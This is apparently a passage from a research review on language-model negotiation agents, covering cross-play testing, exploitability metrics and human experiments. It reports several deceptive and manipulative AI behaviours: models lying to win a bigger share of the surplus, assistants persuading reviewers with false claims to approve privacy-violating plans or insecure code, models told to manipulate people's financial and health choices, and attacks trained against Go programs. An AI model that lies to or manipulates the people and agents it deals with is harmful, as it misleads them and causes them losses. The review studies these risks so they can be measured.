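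The same study also tested the trained buyer against three new seller personas, using the same Qwen3 model with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer's reward was 0.695 with the begging seller, 0.499 with the insulting one and 0.117 with the stubborn one. Liu and colleagues give two conflicting sets of results for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and stubborn sellers, but the trained buyer scored higher than GPT-5.4 in both.

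The stubborn seller is the most informative of the three, since many people also refuse to concede. The transfer ratio relative to the untrained buyer is about 0.65, but that figure again depends on the untrained buyer's frequent overbids. Counting the overbids as failed deals reduces it to about 0.2. The trained buyer still got a deal from this seller in 40% of negotiations, compared with under 7% for GPT-5.4.

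### Does lying pay across many partners?

Neither training study measured deception, so their results cannot show whether lies contributed to the gains. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 commercial models with no special training in negotiation. Every model negotiated with every other in three scenarios adapted from business school courses: a job offer, a licence for an invention and a homeowner haggling with a contractor. An LLM judge counted the lies without knowing which model had written each message.

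In the job and licence negotiations, the side that told more lies tended to get a larger share of the surplus. Telling one more lie per message than the other side, which is an unusually large gap, was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points. A gap of one standard deviation (0.575 lies per message) was associated with about 1.9 extra points. The analysis covered 3,270 deals and adjusted for which two models were negotiating, so the pattern is not simply due to stronger models lying more often.

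This is still a correlation. A negotiator in a strong position may feel free to bluff, or one side's early concessions may encourage the other to exaggerate. The analysis also leaves out failed negotiations, so any lie that drove the other side away doesn't count against lying. It also adjusts for each side's reputation, as rated by another LLM judge. A better reputation went with a smaller share of the surplus, by a similar amount per standard deviation. If lying lowers a negotiator's reputation, the adjustment removes part of any effect lying has through reputation.

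This analysis did not include the haggling scenario, where several models lied much more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.23 lies per message in the other two scenarios and 0.50 in haggling, while o4-mini told 0.06 and 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiating over a single price gives more opportunities to make claims that nobody can check, such as quotes from other contractors.

Frequent lying did not guarantee success in haggling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most and got 42% of the surplus on average, while GPT-5 told 0.29 lies per message and got 63%. This compares different models, so GPT-5 may just be better at haggling. But the result is consistent with *Evolving Deception*, which found that GPT-5 made more deceptive bids when it was allowed to deceive but did not win more contests.

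Success in one setting was also a poor predictor of success in another. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the 13 models in the job and licence negotiations but eleventh in haggling. Researchers therefore need to test a tactic in cross-play on several subjects before calling it general.

### Deception on instruction

An experiment can give better evidence about the effects of lying by telling some agents to lie. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in five settings, one of which was a negotiation. Two AI assistants had to agree on a time for their employers to meet. Each employer's favourite slot clashed with something in the other's diary, but one other slot suited both. Each assistant could see only its own employer's diary.

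Six models played the influencing assistant and three played its target, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing both roles. When told to negotiate fairly, the assistants nearly always chose the compromise. In two other conditions, the influencing assistant was told to hold out for its employer's favourite slot, either by persuading without inventing facts or while being allowed to make false statements. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended with that slot.

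| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as target | Gemma 4 31B as target | GPT-5.4-mini as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Persuade without inventing facts | 1% | 47% | 62% |
| Permission to lie | 53% | 82% | 84% |

The goal was the same in the last two rows, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much lying added. Permission to lie raised the success rate by 22 points with GPT-5.4-mini, 35 with Gemma and 52 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hardest target to persuade.

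This may be because Claude dealt well with arguments but badly with false facts it could not check. In its transcripts, it offered the compromise slot in 94% of negotiations under persuasion but in only 36% when the other assistant could lie. Allowing lies also reduced the share of negotiations targeting Claude that ended without a meeting, from 62% under persuasion to 25%.

This is the best evidence in these four studies that a manipulative tactic can work on models from several developers. The lies also harmed the other employer, who had to give up an hour that was already booked. But the assistants lied because they had permission, so the experiment does not show that training would produce such lies or that learned lies would work equally well.

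In three of the other settings, one assistant asked another, the reviewer, to approve something with a fault: a plan that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered methods. Although the reviewer had documents to check, deception raised approval rates in all three settings, with the smallest increase for the report. Part of the increase came from the design, which let only the deceptive assistants keep trying after a rejection.

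False claims were more strongly associated with approval in the privacy reviews than in the code reviews. In the privacy reviews, the reviewer approved 48% of requests that came with a false claim and 16% of those that did not. In the code reviews, the figures were 48% and 44%. The false claims were not assigned at random, so other differences between the conversations may contribute to these gaps. Many approvals of faulty code that came without a false claim relied partly on statements that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, such as what traffic a server would let through. A scorer that counts only provable lies will miss these statements.

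Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to influence others does not carry over reliably between partners and settings. A safe result with one held-out partner is therefore only weak evidence that a negotiation agent is safe. An evaluator who tested the persuasive assistants only with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seen them almost never succeed and missed their success rates of 47% and 62% with the other two targets.

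### What cross-play can rule out

In cross-play, researchers test an agent against models it did not train with. If their measurements are precise enough to rule out a meaningful advantage against several of these models, they can conclude that the agent's original advantage came from exploiting its training partner. They can then skip an expensive human trial, unless they suspect a tactic that works only on people.

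A gain that persists with held-out partners is harder to interpret, because those partners may have the same weakness as the training partner. Developers train their models on much of the same text and then teach them to be helpful and agreeable, and some models are trained partly on the output of others. Even a simulated buyer that runs on another company's model is therefore similar to the training buyer in ways that matter to a negotiator.

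Test instructions can make simulated partners even more alike. Tabacof and Joglekar told both sides that any deal better than their reservation value beats no deal. Their two larger untrained sellers closed all 1,152 of their negotiations, so neither new buyer ever walked away from them. A trained seller could learn to push very hard against buyers like these, and changing the buyer from GPT to Claude would not reveal the problem.

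Testing with only two buyers also leaves far more uncertainty than the published intervals reflect. The tenfold seller's average gain of 0.050 has a 95% interval from 0.028 to 0.073, which describes how the average might vary with new scenarios but the same two buyers. An estimate of the average gain over all the buyers the seller might meet has to treat these two as a sample of two. The seller's gains were 0.112 with one buyer and −0.012 with the other, and the standard error is half the difference, or 0.062. With a sample of two, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, or about 0.79. That is too wide to be useful on a scale from −0.3 to 1, and more negotiations with the same two buyers would barely narrow it.

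More partners help, but less than their number suggests if they are alike. If an agent's gains with any two models have a correlation of *r*, then *k* models provide about as much information as this many unrelated ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If results from different partner models have a correlation of 0.5, nine models provide only as much information as 1.8 unrelated ones, and no number of models provides more than two unrelated ones would. The 0.5 is invented, and estimating the real correlation would require testing many agents against many partners. But the limit explains why many chatbots cannot stand in for people, since averaging their results does not remove the effect of whatever all the chatbots have in common.

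Researchers can learn more from cross-play by choosing partners that make decisions in different ways. These could include a simulator trained on human messages, a simple program that leaves after two unreasonable offers, and a model that isn't told to prefer a deal. Such partners would be especially useful for catching stubbornness and extreme opening offers, which work only if the other side stays.

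Tests against held-out partners would be less useful for invented deadlines and rival buyers, which most partners cannot check. How much a person concedes in response to such a lie depends on how much they want the item and how much they trust the seller, and swapping one model for another does not measure either.

Partners also stop being held out once they influence the agent's design. A developer who tries 20 versions of a seller and keeps the one that does best against Claude has selected for the ability to exploit Claude's weaknesses, even if Claude never appeared in training. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided most of this problem by deciding almost entirely in advance which training step of each seller to test. A developer who wants to compare many versions can reserve another group of partners for a single final test.

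## What can exploitability metrics say about manipulation?

Cross-play measures how well an agent does with the partners researchers happen to have. Exploitability measures the worst case, which is how much the most dangerous opponent could gain against a given strategy. If a simulated buyer is highly exploitable, an agent's high score against it may reflect the buyer's weakness more than the agent's skill. The measure comes from research on games such as poker and needs some adjustment for bargaining. Even then, it does not show whether an opponent gains through lies or honest moves.

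### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose at random, with an equal chance of each move.

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. As Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, explain, every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same average payoff, known as the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy *s* is how far below this value the worst opponent can push it:

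exploitability of *s* = *v* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*)

Here *v* is the value of the game and *u*(*s*, *t*) is the average payoff of *s* against an opponent playing *t*. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Choosing randomly with equal probability among the three moves has an exploitability of 0.

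An unexploitable strategy can still be bad at exploiting others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, random play is unexploitable but only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) found that a nearly unexploitable program for a small poker game won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent. The paper also notes that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns.

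### Bargaining needs a reference point

Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides gain from a deal, and it has many equilibria, so the formula has no single value to start from. Suppose the buyer and seller of the bag of rice each name a price at the same time and trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If both name $1.80, neither can do better by changing their price alone, since a lower bid or a higher asking price would lose the deal. The same is true of any price between $1.00 and $2.00. Not trading can also be an equilibrium, for example if the seller asks for $5.00 and the buyer bids $0.10.

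*ApproxED* (2023) uses a definition of exploitability that applies to any game, which is how much the players could gain by changing their own strategies while the others stay the same. But that score describes a pair of strategies together. It is zero when both players name $1.80, even though the seller then gets 80% of the surplus.

Researchers have to state the baseline for measuring exploitability, such as an equal split or the payoff of an untrained agent. A simulated buyer that accepts any price up to $2.00 can lose the whole surplus to the seller. Its exploitability is 50 percentage points relative to an equal split, but only 20 relative to untrained sellers if they already get 80% of the surplus.

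Researchers using an exploitability metric have to state whose payoff it measures. In a zero-sum game, the opponent who gains most also does the most damage. But in bargaining, the most damaging opponent may be one who refuses every deal and gains nothing. A study of manipulation therefore needs to measure what a self-interested opponent gains separately from what the other side loses.

### A seller who lies about quality

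Suppose an item is worth either 100 or 40 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The item is worth nothing to the seller if it goes unsold. An honest seller makes no claim about quality and asks 65. The buyer always accepts, since the item is worth 70 on average.

A lying seller always says the item is the good one and asks 90. A buyer who believes everything pays 90, which is 25 more than the 65 the seller would earn without lying. A buyer who ignores the claim still values the item at 70 and refuses, so the liar earns nothing. If a share *q* of buyers believe the claim, the liar earns 90*q* on average, which exceeds 65 only if *q* is above about 72%.

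| Buyers who believe the claim | Liar's average income | Compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | +25 |
| 80% | 72 | +7 |
| 60% | 54 | −11 |
| 0% | 0 | −65 |

The gain of 25 comes from a weakness in the believing buyer, while the loss of 65 comes from a weakness the seller acquired by specialising in such buyers. Both weaknesses are sometimes called exploitability, so a report should specify whether it means the simulated partner's or the trained agent's. A very exploitable partner makes high training scores easy to get, whereas a very exploitable agent is a risk to its owner once the agent meets someone else.

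Neither figure measures the harm to buyers, and an unprofitable lie can still hurt most of the people who hear it. If 60% of people believe the claim, lying costs the seller money, and the tactic's transfer ratio is negative (−11 ÷ 25 = −0.44). But those 60% still pay 90 for something worth 70 on average, so they lose an average of 20 each instead of the 5 they would have gained from the honest seller.

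The 72% threshold also depends on the seller having only one chance to name a price. If the seller could drop to 65 after a refusal, and the sceptics then bought, it would earn 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 65 = 80 when 60% of buyers believed the lie. Lying would then pay as long as anyone believed it. In a real negotiation, some sceptics would leave after hearing a claim they thought was false, so the threshold would fall between 0 and 72%.

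The believing buyer would pay almost 100 for an item described as good, so a best-responding seller could earn about 100, though not all of this requires a lie. A seller who always revealed the quality truthfully could charge 100 for a good item and 40 for a bad one, for an average of 70. A seller who mentioned the quality only when it was good could average 85 from a buyer who inferred nothing from silence. The false claim therefore earns the seller 30 points more than full disclosure but only 15 more than selective silence. To measure how exploitable a partner is by deception, researchers need to find the best response twice, with and without deceptive tactics, and the result depends on which tactics they count as deceptive.

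### Training an agent to find the weakness

Exact exploitability is impractical to calculate in large games because the calculation must cover every possible situation. One version of poker has about 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, and written negotiation has no fixed list of moves. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the strategy they want to test and train a new agent to beat it. Because the strategy no longer changes, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response.

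Training a negotiation agent against a fixed simulated partner does the same thing, even if the developer doesn't think of it as an attack. The cologne buyer trained by Liu and colleagues captured an average of 76.6% of the surplus from the seller it trained against, so that seller was exploitable by at least 26.6 percentage points relative to an equal split.

A trained attacker's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might have gained more. In two games small enough for an exact answer, Timbers and colleagues' attackers found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, they found only 69% of it against a program that calls every bet. In chess, training produced an exploit against an early version of a program but not against later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never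 won a game against the later versions.

A falling exploitability score is ambiguous. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers were trained against a program that plays Liar's Poker. They earned about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. The program probably became harder to exploit, but the attackers may also have missed more of its remaining weaknesses.

The uncertainty is worse when researchers want to know how much lying adds to an attacker's gains. They could train one attacker that may lie and another that may not, then subtract the second's gains from the first's, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. If the honest attacker trains badly, lying will seem more valuable than it is. Both attackers need the same training budget and several runs each.

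### What the attacks on Go programs showed

The best-known exploit found this way is in the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play much better than any person.

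The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Human amateurs see the danger and beat the adversary, which shows that a tactic can work on a machine and still fail on people.

How well the attack works on other programs is harder to interpret. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Yet one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, then beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used it against several more programs. Several programs shared the weakness, but the adversary's way of exploiting it was tuned to KataGo.

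A negotiation agent could show the same pattern. If it gains nothing from a held-out partner, that partner may be immune to the tactic, or the tactic may just need adapting. A little extra training against the new partner would help tell these apart.

Some exploits depend on the rules of the simulation. An earlier adversary beat KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too soon under computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues report that their attacker found a similar trick, and they note that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the other side. A negotiation program that counts an ambiguous "fine" as accepting a price could produce the same kind of false win.

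Later defences have stopped the original attack but not new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the table, the defender examined about 500 positions per move with light search and about 65,000 with heavy search.

| Defence | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training | None | 91% with light search; 56% for a later version with heavy search |
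| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | A few per cent at most | 81% with light search; 42% with heavy search |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 2.5% with light search | 78% with heavy search |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary that beat the second defender 81% of the time won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions. But a defence that seemed to stop the known attack completely failed against a new one. Similarly, a simulated buyer that has learned to reject one invented deadline may still fall for a reworded one, so developers should test it with newly trained sellers.

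### Trading gain for safety

Restricted Nash responses address the exploitability an agent acquires by specialising. Johanson and colleagues start with a model of the opponent that may be wrong. They solve a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely, knowing the agent's strategy. The agent's solution is a best response to the model when *p* = 1 and an equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0. They prove that, for any *p* above 0, no strategy that is equally safe in the worst case earns more against the model than this solution.

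They tested this in two-player poker. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The averages against the seven other programs are calculated from the published results.

| Target program | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
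| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |

The best response to A60 won enormous sums from A60 but lost to every other program. The restricted response gave up almost three-quarters of that gain but roughly broke even with the others. Values of *p* close to 1 can give a better trade-off, and *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) lists 0.95 and 0.99 as typical choices. Johanson and colleagues also tested players against two unfamiliar programs. A player that switched between several restricted responses won more from them than a near-equilibrium player did, while one that switched between pure best responses did poorly.

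The poker guarantee requires a zero-sum game, but *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a version for other games. In the example of the lying seller, suppose the buyer believes the claim with probability *p* and otherwise acts in its own interest, which means ignoring the claim. Lying then beats honesty only if *p* is above 72%.

This makes an agent safer for its owner but not more honest, since the seller still lies at *p* = 0.9. A tactic that disappears at a lower *p* may still work on people, not just on the simulated partner. The free opponent is never fooled by a claim that the seller would make whether or not it was true, but people often are. If 80% of people would believe the lie, a seller trained at *p* = 0.6 would drop a tactic that works on most of them.

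### Game theory and the used-car salesbots

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared five commercial and open models with the predictions of game theory. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and an offer. Once the bid reached the asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. The study's reference point was an equal split of the surplus, which is the Nash bargaining solution here because both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

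When both sides knew both price limits, sellers got between 43% and 50% of the surplus, close to the reference. When only one side knew both limits, that side got less than half of the surplus with all five models. Informed sellers got 28% to 42%, and informed buyers got 32% to 37%, although theory predicts that the informed side would get most of the surplus.

The prediction is less firm than it sounds because it comes from models of bargaining in which the informed party can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer or use delay as a signal. But even without the theory, it is odd that informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers got 29%, since they got 48% when the buyer also knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gave way to the other side's extreme opening offers. Informed sellers also gave ground in Cosentino and colleagues' car-sale negotiations, where making models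 state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

On an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading without technically lying, the informed models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed models' credulity, or readiness to accept claims they could not check, averaged 2.25 to 2.69, where 2 is neutral. So the informed models still came out behind, even though they misled partners who were mildly inclined to believe them. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models.

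The training results are further evidence that the sellers' gains did not come from their lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained sellers with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. CISPO raised prices more and produced the seller that overcharged its buyer. Yet the buyer's credulity hardly changed with the CISPO seller, while it rose by 0.46 points with the GRPO seller.

The CISPO seller also shows why gain and harm need separate figures. The buyer's average payoff fell by 66% of the surplus, while the seller's rose by only 18% of it. Much of the difference was value lost when negotiations failed. The published figures are not fully consistent, because the combined loss of 48 points should equal the 28-point fall in the deal rate, but the buyer lost far more than the seller gained on either figure.

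Nobody trained new opponents to beat the trained agents, so how exploitable they became is unknown. One small warning sign is that trained buyers became about 0.11 points more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. Training both sides together produced deals that favoured sellers and reduced the two sides' combined payoff by up to 14% of the surplus.

### Why nobody can compute exploitability for people

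Calculating exploitability requires a fixed strategy that an attacker can face as often as it likes, but people change as they play. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) had people play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. The participants played almost at random against unexploitable opponents but learned to take advantage of exploitable ones. An agent that looks for a person's weaknesses may therefore teach that person to look for the agent's weaknesses. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* adds that an opponent may play badly at first to set a trap.

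The amount of data needed is also a problem. Johanson and colleagues typically observed five million hands to model one poker program. No person will negotiate that many times, and data pooled from many people describes a mix of believers and sceptics rather than any one person.

A model fitted to human choices can partly stand in for people. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* reports that such a network predicted people's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma much better than earlier methods. *Models that learn how humans learn* describes another that captured habits standard learning models missed. Both studies involved repeated choices between a few options, which is much simpler than conversation.

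Even a model that predicts ordinary behaviour well can be a poor test of manipulation, because an attacker trained against it will look for whatever it gets wrong. Johanson and colleagues' model of a poker program predicted that the program would call in any situation where they had never observed it. A best response to the model could profit from that prediction even if the real program would have folded. A model fitted to mostly honest human negotiations has a similar gap, since its data include few invented deadlines and its predictions of how people react to them are partly guesses. An attacker's score against this model can't distinguish a tactic that exploits a human weakness from one that exploits a wrong prediction.

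A fitted model can still suggest which tactics to try on people, but it cannot establish a limit on how far people can be manipulated. Researchers can measure the effect of one known tactic without such a limit. In the example of the lying seller, they would measure what share of people would pay 90 after hearing the claim. With 300 buyers and a share near 72%, they could estimate it to within about five percentage points either way. A second group would have to see the same price without the claim, because some people might have paid 90 anyway.

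## What have experiments with human participants found?

The most direct way to check a simulated negotiation is to run the same negotiation with people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this, using 2,000 simulated conversations and 290 human participants. The factors that influenced the outcome differed between the simulations and the human experiment, and in one scenario the same change to the AI agent had opposite effects. However, the agents followed prompts instead of using tactics learned in training, and the study did not compare an agent with and without a manipulative tactic.

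### The same conversations with models and people

GPT-4o played both sides in the simulations. In the human study, people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, took over one side and talked to AI agents with the same settings.

Two of the five scenarios were hiring negotiations. A job candidate and an AI hiring manager had to agree on a salary between $100,000 and $120,000 and a starting date between June and August. Each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth. In the high-stakes version, one side lost a point for each point the other gained. In the low-stakes version, the candidate cared less about the date, so a trade could benefit both sides. For example, moving the start from 1 June to 1 August in return for an extra $5,000 would gain the candidate 700 points and the manager 900.

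In the other three scenarios, the AI agent knew something it had a reason to hide. For example, a sales agent knew that a mid-priced laptop suited the customer perfectly, but its goal was to sell more expensive ones. Another agent had a reason to play down travel restrictions during a flu outbreak, and the third had a reason to hide how little two professionals had in common.

Cohen and colleagues varied five traits of the agent: warmth, expertise, adaptability, transparency, and the ability to infer what the other side was thinking. A transparent agent sometimes showed its private reasoning to the other side. The simulated people had high or low levels of extraversion and agreeableness, and the human participants completed a questionnaire that measured the same two traits. An LLM judge scored the conversations on measures such as deals, points and truthfulness, and the participants gave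 their own ratings. Cohen and colleagues then used a statistical method to estimate how strongly each trait influenced each outcome.

In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality had the largest effects. Agreeable candidates scored fewer points in both the high-stakes and low-stakes versions, while the agent's traits made little difference. With real candidates, the agent's traits mattered most, especially transparency, which was associated with fewer points in the high-stakes version and more in the low-stakes one. In both studies, extraverted candidates tended to score more points.

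In the laptop sale, transparency lowered the judge's ratings of truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit when the customer was simulated, but raised them when the customer was a person. If this reversal is real, it is a more serious problem than a weaker effect in people, because researchers who know that simulations exaggerate an effect can scale it down, but scaling it down would not correct its direction.

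The judge and the participants also disagreed with each other. People rated a transparent sales agent as less truthful, although the judge rated it as more truthful. Perhaps seeing a seller's private plan to push expensive models made them distrust it even when its statements became more accurate. Simulated and human results matched better in a scenario labelled "Emotion", where transparency helped the agent communicate and achieve its goals with both kinds of partner. (The study's main text and appendix disagree about which scenario had this label.)

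The human results are uncertain because each scenario had only 58 participants, about a dozen for each version of the agent. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 13 people per group, or even 8, would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the standard formula gives about 63. Their statistical method also doesn't test for significance, so some of the apparent effects, including the reversal, could be due to chance. The experiment also had little chance of detecting an effect of agreeableness in people, since 265 of the 290 participants counted as highly agreeable.

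### Manipulative cues and changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues did compare more and less manipulative versions of a model, with far more people, but their experiments tested persuasion rather than bargaining. The model was meant to change an opinion or a choice, and nobody made an offer or had a reservation value.

The study consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The participants were 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each person first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance task, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health task they chose between two food supplements.

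The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third, people read information cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

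Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could back it with money by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, investing an extra bonus in their chosen funds, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented. The table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or cards supported, out of those who had started on the other side. It also shows how many of all participants committed money. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

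| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched sides, finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched sides, health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money, public policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Committed money, finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money, health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Talking to the model usually changed more minds than reading the cards did, but this does not show that manipulation was responsible, because people could ask the model questions and get answers. The cards also differed by topic. The health cards imitated reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison.

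Comparing the two versions of the model is more informative. In the public policy conversations, the only ones with cue counts, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of one version's messages and 8.8% of the other's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four public policy outcomes, which also included strengthening an existing view and signing a petition.

The more manipulative version could still be modestly more effective. It produced about 3 percentage points more switching, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 points less to 9 points more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing manipulative tactics, because the instructions could have changed much else about the conversation and the less manipulative version still used some manipulative cues.

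The instruction to manipulate did change some outcomes in the other two subjects. In finance, the share of people whose existing preference grew much stronger rose from 42% to 49% with the instruction. In health, switching rose from 41% to 55%, but the version without the instruction may just have been worse at conversation. People found both health versions repetitive, and they rated the one without the instruction as less knowledgeable and less helpful. Without cue counts for these subjects, it is unclear how much of either increase came from manipulation.

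The results also differed by cue. People tended to change their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of cues and outcomes they compared, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

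Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though those views had strengthened less. A tactic's effect on American crowd workers may therefore not predict its effect in other countries well.

With simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of the model's public policy messages when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those with people, but the ratio between them was similar (2.9, compared with 3.4 with people). Part of the difference in rates may come from the prompts rather than the behaviour of the simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could prompt the model more aggressively because no real people would see the messages.

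### People as harder negotiating partners

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied negotiation in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and the first to capture their two secret target regions wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private chat with an opponent and make a non-binding deal, such as a promise not to attack.

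In games between models, an agent that could negotiate won 22.2% of the time, compared with 12.3% for one that could not.

Forty students and faculty members at the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions. The "average model" in the table is the average of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

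| Measure | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

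People rejected more deals than the models did and almost never promised to send troops to an opponent. Their deal rate is given as 73.5% in the paper's introduction and 83.5% elsewhere, but both figures are well below the models' rate. These results fit the earlier evidence that simulated partners are too accommodating.

The evidence that people break more promises than the models do is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues write in their abstract that people are significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference between people and the average model is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). People differ significantly only from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

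The human deception rate is missing because the researchers identified deception from the private reasoning that accompanied each model's messages, and people left no such record. Broken promises are a poor substitute because a player can make a promise sincerely and later change their mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, deceived its opponents more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements.

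O'Neill and colleagues then told agents to deceive when necessary. The share of their negotiations containing a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. But telling agents to bargain more aggressively raised their win rate almost as much, to 30.9%. All the opponents were models, so nobody knows whether the deceptive agents would do as well against people, who accept fewer deals.

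The existing games with people might give a first indication. If the AI opponents' private reasoning from those games was saved, O'Neill and colleagues could use it to identify the lies the AIs told people and check how often people acted on them. Other teams could not do this, because O'Neill and colleagues do not plan to release the human data, to protect participants' privacy.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and older models traded among themselves from the same starting positions. People's proposals were again refused more often than the models', but people never traded with models, so the results cannot show how well the tactics of either would have worked on the other.

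### What changes when people think the partner is an AI

People may also respond differently to the same offer if they believe it comes from an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated this effect by using only human players and labelling each opponent "Human" or "AI" on screen. Players did not know which label others saw for them. Each group of three divided 12 points, and any two members could agree on a split, even one that left the third with nothing. The 2,234 people in the final sample kept the same partners and labels for ten rounds.

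In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those with the human label. The difference began with the first offer, when players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players with the AI label also took part in slightly fewer final agreements (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but about 71% of the gap in earnings came from worse terms when they did take part. There was little sign that the gap shrank over the ten rounds.

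The experiment shows that people offer less to a partner they take to be an AI. Because players could communicate only by proposing and accepting splits, it did not test whether people are more or less likely to believe such a partner's claims.

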